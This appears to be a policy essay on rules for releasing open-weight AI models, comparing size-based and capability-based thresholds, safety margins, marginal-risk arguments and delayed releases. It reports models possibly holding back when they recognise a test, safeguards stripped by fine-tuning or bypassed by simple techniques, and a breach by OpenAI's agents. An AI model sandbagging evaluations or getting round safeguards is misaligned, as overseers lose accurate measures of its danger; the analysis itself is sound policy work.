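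The framework also gives some numbers. In cybersecurity, a model stays at the lowest risk level if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category when given ten attempts at each. Above that, Meta provisionally rates it High until it has tested it on more realistic attacks. If attempts were independent, a model would reach 75% in ten attempts with a success rate *p* per attempt of only

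$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.75 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx 13\%$$

so the first screen is fairly strict. A model that succeeded 8% of the time would pass it, at 57%, and yet would almost certainly solve the same challenge given 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, which makes the hundredth less valuable than this suggests, but an attacker with a downloaded model can keep going for as long as they can pay for electricity.

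In the 2026 version, Meta rates a model High if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, where the old version required it to "uniquely enable" one, so more models should be rated High. But the consequence of that rating changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This is reasonable for a hosted model, but an open one needs safeguards that survive further training. FAR.AI's researchers got Llama 3.1 8B to answer 98% of dangerous requests after removing its safeguards. Until someone finds sturdier ones, an honest test of an open model rated High should still lead Meta not to release it.

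The framework is weakest on future improvements. Meta considers the tools and supporting software that exist when it tests a model, and it reviews the framework with the next 12 months in mind. But the framework does not require a model to be below the threshold by a set margin to allow for better tools later.

Other developers of open models do some of the same work. OpenAI did worst-case training on gpt-oss-120b but not on gpt-oss-20b. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Swiss project behind Apertus tested versions of its release candidates with the refusals removed and asked how much more they offered than a quick web search. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

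### Four sizes and a safety margin

An invented family shows how much depends on the margin. Suppose a developer tests four sizes on a hazardous task, scored from 0 to 100, and sets the threshold at 60. It knows from earlier models that outsiders' fine-tuning and better tools add about 4 points a year after release, and it wants published models to stay below the threshold for two years. If *s* is the score after strong elicitation, *g* the yearly gain, *h* the number of years and *T* the threshold, the rule is

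$$s + gh < T$$

with a margin *gh* of 8 points. The competing rule, based on size, is to publish everything except the largest model.

| Size | Score as released | After elicitation | With margin | Size rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 9 | 27 | 35 | publish | publish |
| 14B | 16 | 41 | 49 | publish | publish |
| 70B | 28 | 55 | 63 | publish | withhold |
| 400B | 47 | 72 | 80 | withhold | withhold |

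A developer who tested the models only as released would find all four below 60 and could publish all of them. Testing with strong elicitation rules out the 400B model, as the size rule does. The size and capability rules disagree only over the 70B model, because of the margin. Its score is 5 points below the threshold today and, rising 4 points a year, would cross it after 15 months, when a model already released could no longer be withdrawn.

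The 14B model would also cross, after almost five years. No margin lasts forever if models keep improving after release. A margin is meant to allow time for defenses such as better screening of DNA orders, and two years may be too short for those.

Parameter and capability rules can also disagree when a large model is weak. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models*, 2026), though it uses only 17 billion for any one token. It scores 14 on an index of general ability, while the 30B Muse Glimmer, released 16 months later, scores 35 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Glimmer*, 2026). A limit of 100 billion total parameters would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. The index doesn't measure danger, but a difference that large is enough reason not to judge a model's capability by its size.

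### Comparing with what is already public

Developers often justify an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. On this basis, Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The reasoning is sound for one model at a time, because withholding a model protects very little if an equally dangerous one is already on thousands of hard drives. But small steps add up, as with the staged release of GPT-2. In the invented example, suppose the best public model scores 58 after the same elicitation, and developers may publish any model that adds no more than 3 points. The 70B model passes easily. A later model can then score 61 and the next 64. After five such steps the limit is 73, high enough to allow the 400B model that both of the other rules would have withheld.

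Judging models by marginal risk also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Once one company publishes a dangerous model, all its competitors can say that theirs add no risk. The Apertus comparison with a web search is more stable, because publishing another model doesn't directly make search results more dangerous. A sensible compromise would be to treat marginal risk as a reason for more caution or less urgency, while keeping a fixed threshold that no comparison can override. Developers should also test the comparison models as thoroughly as their own, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss.

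Developers can also delay releasing a model's weights, an option between publishing them immediately and withholding them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, and Axios reports that the company let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. The weights were still not public four days after the August 14 announcement, but they were out by mid-September. Anthropic had done something similar with Mythos Preview, whose partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A delay of weeks gives defenders less time than Mythos Preview's partners had, and many defenders need months to install fixes. It is still better than no delay, and a rule that only permits or forbids release would exclude it.

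### What testing costs a small developer

If every open release required worst-case training like OpenAI's and a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, only large companies could afford to publish weights.

Most models don't need extensive capability testing. A developer can start with cheap automated tests and go further only if the model does well on them, as Meta does. Wei and colleagues greatly improved a 32B model's hacking ability for less than $36. Outside organizations can also help, as when Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus tested the hacking ability of the Apertus project's model. Governments could offer that kind of help more widely, and it would cost little compared with training a model.

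Testing is harder for people who only fine-tune another developer's model. There are thousands of them, and few have any experience with weapons tests. Meta lets minor modifications of its own models inherit the original rating. The same rule would work for outsiders if the original developer had tested how capable the model could become with further training. It wouldn't cover a change as large as GLM-5.3, but a company that can make such a change can also afford to test the result.

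### When a low score is misleading

A model may recognize a test and hold back, so a low score does not prove that it lacks a dangerous capability. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a follow-up analysis that found signs of changed behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch. That is somewhat reassuring for this model, but the analysis may have missed other cases. Training a model on the hazardous task helps reveal what it can do, because rewarding success makes it harder for the model to keep underperforming, although this is not guaranteed to work. Google's results for Gemini 3.7 Flash suggest that smaller models need the same checks.

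Testers may also fail to bring out everything the model can do. The GLM models show how much a good-faith test could miss. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and announced GLM-5.3 less than two months later. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' general index, 7 points above GLM-5.2, and its largest gains were in coding and cybersecurity. Both models share the same base model, so a well-funded group could in principle have made similar improvements to GLM-5.2's public weights. This is the best argument for a margin, and it suggests that the margin should be larger in domains like hacking, where a model can practice against a target and get clear feedback on whether it succeeded.

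Saturated benchmarks pose only a limited threat to a release rule. When every model scores near the top, developers can't use the scores to distinguish between models or to show that any of them is safe to release. They may therefore withhold a harmless model, but they can correct that mistake with a harder test.

Contamination can also distort comparisons between models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that CAISI had written and kept out of training data. A developer that compares its own model with GLM-5.2 on public benchmarks might therefore overestimate the capability of public alternatives and conclude too easily that releasing its own model would add nothing.

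### Thresholds that are too vague to fail

A capability rule depends on its threshold, and many thresholds leave the company to decide whether a model has crossed them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use words like "meaningful", "significant" and "substantially" in their definitions. Meta defines a substantial contribution as a "material factor" in the outcome, which replaces one judgment with another. Size rules have an advantage here because comparing a parameter count with a fixed limit requires no such judgment.

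The remedy is for developers to specify which test results would meet each definition before they see the scores, as Meta does with its 75% limit in cybersecurity. METR asked OpenAI for published criteria of this kind before the release of gpt-oss and didn't fully get them. A developer can tune a model to fall just below a fixed number, and a test can become obsolete. An outside body could withhold some tests from developers and replace them regularly. Even with those flaws, a published number lets outsiders see when a company has changed its limit, which they can't do when the company decides "holistically".

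### What a wrong release could cost

GLM-5.2 is an example of a strong model published without such a rule. The nonprofit SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability and equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. AISI also rated it equal to Opus 4.6 on short tasks.

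Its willingness to help matters less than how capable it was when Z.ai published the weights, since users could have trained the refusals out of a more cautious open model. Z.ai then released the weights of a more capable model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if people distrust open models. CAISI's own assessment also found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

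Defenders benefit from open models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems during a breach by OpenAI's agents. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this benefit is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

For biology, one AI safety researcher has estimated that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Most of that comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the researcher takes to have killed around 30 million people. An extra 0.1% a year would account for

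$$0.001 \times 30{,}000{,}000 = 30{,}000$$

expected deaths, so the full estimate requires a probability about three times higher, or some worse pandemics. These are guesses about how many people would try and how often they would succeed, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Even a tenth of the estimate would be a very high price for a mistaken release.

The same researcher nevertheless declined to campaign against such releases, because open models also help outsiders study how to keep more powerful AI under control, and the researcher considers losing that control the larger danger. A critic replied that safety researchers outside the big companies mostly work with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and have made little use of the largest open ones. If so, most of the research benefit comes from the small models, and a developer could provide it while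 withholding the large ones. This is probably the best case for releasing by size. The small models would still have to pass a test, and the critic expected them to reach the dangerous level eventually too.

Developers can also remove some of the danger from small models before training by leaving virology papers out of the training text. This makes the model little less useful to customers, who rarely choose an 8B model for its knowledge of virology. If the model never learned the material, removing its refusals won't expose it. Someone could add the knowledge back by fine-tuning, but they would have to find the texts and do the training.

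### One model under two names

Anthropic can offer the same model with different safeguards and access rules, an option that no open-weight developer has. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Because the two have the same parameters, training compute and underlying capability, a regulator could not determine which version is safer to offer by measuring the model itself.

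Anthropic can also suspend access to a model after releasing it. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it did so with Fable 5 in June 2026, around the time the US government restricted who could use the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 about a day later, and no government or company can suspend access to it.

A capability threshold has to work differently for hosted models and open weights. A company that hosts its model can release it above the threshold and rely on safeguards. A developer that releases open weights has to stop publishing at the threshold, because whatever it gives to security researchers it also gives to everyone else.
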